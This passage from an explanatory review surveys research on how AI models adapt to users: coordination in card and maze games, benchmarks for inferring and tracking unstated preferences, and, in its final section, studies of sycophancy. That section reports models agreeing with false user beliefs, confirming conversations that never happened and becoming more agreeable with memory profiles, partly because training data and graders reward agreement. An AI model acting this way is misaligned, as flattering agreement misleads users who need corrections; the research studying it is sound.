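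An assistant can also ask the user a few questions instead of reading old conversations. Wan and colleagues describe an earlier method that treats each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared components, like the fruit values on the grid. It estimates the weights by asking the person about ten times which of two answers they prefer. This takes the user some effort, but it avoids guessing from behaviour that may have had other causes.

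### Strangers in a card game and a maze

If an assistant adapts to its partner, the two should work together better over time. Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (November 2026) tested this in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, using a version of the card game *The Mind*. Two players each receive cards numbered from 1 to 100 and must lay them all down in ascending order without communicating. A long pause suggests that a player's lowest card is high, so each player has to learn how fast the other plays.

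The study compared 150 people with ten language models and with three agents that operated the game on a screen. The text models had no clock, so the researchers told them how much time had passed. All played with the same simple programs as partners. Some of the language models played faster and more accurately than people did in the most efficient human games. Larger models mostly played as though they were using Bayes' rule to infer the partner's card from the length of the pause.

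The table shows how often people and GPT-6 Astra played a card too early with two partners that also adjusted their speed. One partner waits in proportion to its card's value, and the other uses Bayes' rule.

| Player and partner | First third of the game | Last third |
|---|---|---|
| People, proportional partner | 18.8% | 12.6% |
| People, Bayesian partner | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, proportional partner | 9.5% | 9.4% |
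| GPT-6 Astra, Bayesian partner | 10.0% | 7.2% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that people adapted to their partners and that GPT-6 Astra adapted only to a limited extent. This is convincing for the proportional partner but less so for the Bayesian one. With the Bayesian partner, the model's errors fell by 28%, about the same proportion as people's, and it had fewer errors to correct at the start. The model also played only ten games with each partner, while people played 30, so a real improvement would be harder to detect.

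Other results in the study support the researchers' conclusion better. People became faster and more accurate with two of the five partners, while no model did so with more than one. People also changed strategy with the kind of partner, whereas a single strategy usually described each model's play with everyone. So a model can respond sensibly to each pause and still treat every partner alike. But some of the *Overcooked* programs that GPT-6 Astra and other models wrote in advance did detect when a partner departed from a convention, so a model may be able to write an adaptive policy as code without following one in live play.

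Models that can talk to each other may still coordinate poorly. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two models copies of the same six-by-six maze, each with a different half of the cells hidden. The models had to share what they could see and agree on every move. Of 32 models, most could solve at least part of such mazes alone, and about half solved nearly all of them when they saw the whole maze. Almost all did significantly worse when working with a copy of themselves, even compared with a single model given both partly hidden copies.

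In one failed attempt, two copies of Grok-3 used coordinates such as (1, 2), but one put the row first and the other put the column first. The start and goal were at (1, 1) and (5, 5), which look the same either way, so neither copy detected the mismatch. o3 did better partly because its first message defined the coordinates, stated the starting position and requested the missing cells. A weaker model did much better when it took over after a stronger model had handled the first few messages.

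These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Both players also wanted to reach the same exit, so these failures differ from misjudging a user's taste. But people use ambiguous terms too, and an assistant that doesn't check what they mean may answer the wrong question.

### Preferences that the user never states

Several earlier benchmarks test whether a model can infer preferences from long conversations. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) uses one of them, PersonaMem-v2, which has 1,000 invented people with over 20,000 preferences in total. These people never state the preference being tested, so the model has to infer it by combining hints from their choices, reactions and habits.

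*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well 54 language models predicted real people's answers to questions about their preferences. Forty-two participants logged their daily lives for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 questions, each with four options. The researchers filled gaps in the logs with invented events, so about half of the roughly 440 events for each person were real.

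| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy of 54 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.8% |
| The full log | 47.2% |
| The log and a written profile | 50.7% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the models gained almost ten points from general knowledge of people's preferences, as a good stationary policy can. The log added about 12 points and the profile only 3.5 more, although the profile might have added more if the models had seen it first. The best model reached 55.0% with the log alone. When models also received a vague summary of the person's own survey answers, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 73.2%. Removing the events that the researchers had invented lowered accuracy with the log by 2 to 11 points in the four models tested, so those events provided some of the evidence.

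The benchmark also tests whether models can predict if a person would have welcomed help at a particular moment. Participants said yes for 111 of 254 moments. The usual score for this task, F1, balances missed opportunities against unwanted offers. An assistant that always offered help would score about 61%. The best of the ten models tested scored 70.5%. Several models, all smaller or older than those at the top of the preference test, did no better than always offering help.

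Preferences can also change without the user saying so. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes to explore questions through Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The benchmark contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users, and 4,245 questions, each with five possible replies. If a preference has changed, one of the replies fits the old preference.

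In results dated November 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 did best of 25 models, choosing the right reply 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below 20%, the level of random guessing. Scores could fall this low because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the conversation history, which removed the easy ones. When models were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if they had picked evenly among the four wrong replies. They were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. The models therefore struggled mostly to find and apply preferences at all, and changes made this slightly harder.

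Li and colleagues also tested two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences. With the full conversation history, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5%. With only the relevant conversations, they scored 27.0% and 58.0%, so the length of the history was not the main problem. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised those scores to 49% and 69%.

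Memory systems did not solve this problem. Searching the history for passages similar to the question lowered the score of every model tested because, for example, a conversation about a promotion does not mention how the user likes to receive advice. When the two newer models took notes from the relevant conversations and answered from those notes, their scores fell to 21.5% and 42.0%. An accurate note, such as "prefers Socratic discussion", may be misleading six months later.

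People can often infer how an event changed a user's preference. When three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions. But an assistant shouldn't assume that every event changes its user's preferences. The researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks, and only 17.5% of planned events led to large changes in several related preferences. After a promotion, for example, it may be better for the assistant to ask whether the user still wants a discussion.

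### Agreement in place of adaptation

A profile can record both what a user likes and what they believe, and an assistant should treat the two differently. A shorter answer is better for a user who likes short answers, but agreeing with a user's false belief does not improve the answer. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with or flatter users when a correction would serve them better. It resembles successful adaptation because the answer matches what the user believes or likes.

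*OP-Bench* (2026) tests for several forms of sycophancy. An assistant may accept a false statement because it fits the user's profile, or support an exaggerated version of the user's values. It may also confirm a memory of a conversation that never took place.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from each of 38 people. They then gave five models online forum posts in which people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and measured how often the models found no fault with the writer. Adding a memory profile of a participant increased this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

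Some of this effect did not depend on the particular user, since Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after synthetic conversations that came from no participant. By contrast, political explanations moved closer to a participant's views only when the model could infer those views accurately from the conversations, as one would expect from adaptation to the individual.

Agreement with a user can also be right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only agreement with claims that called for a correction or a qualification. They wrote 3,298 test messages for invented users and tested 14 models on them. In results from October 2026, placing the matching user's profile directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation also increased inappropriate agreement, even when the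 conversation was with a different user. Long analytical text with no personal content slightly reduced it.

Training rewards may be part of the cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human judgements that developers can use for training. In two of them, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In the third, which sampled people from five countries to capture diverse values, the margin was only 1.5 points. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, but a model trained on such data could still learn that agreement earns reward whether or not the user is right.

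Automatic graders can make inappropriate agreement more common. In one experiment, researchers selected values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a grader favour agreement. They then trained a small model with graders told either to emphasise or to suppress these values. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher with the graders told to emphasise them than with those told to suppress them. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

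Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend collecting judgements from more representative groups of people, and balancing the data so that it does not reward agreement where a correction is needed. They did not test whether these changes make personalised assistants less sycophantic. Their results also suggest that developers could show the model less of the user's profile for factual questions, and keep it for choices of tone, length and detail. Jain and colleagues suggest that models may be able to detect when they are mirroring a user, which could let developers intervene. GPT-5.1's result shows that a memory profile does not always make a model more agreeable, although the study does not explain why that model differed.
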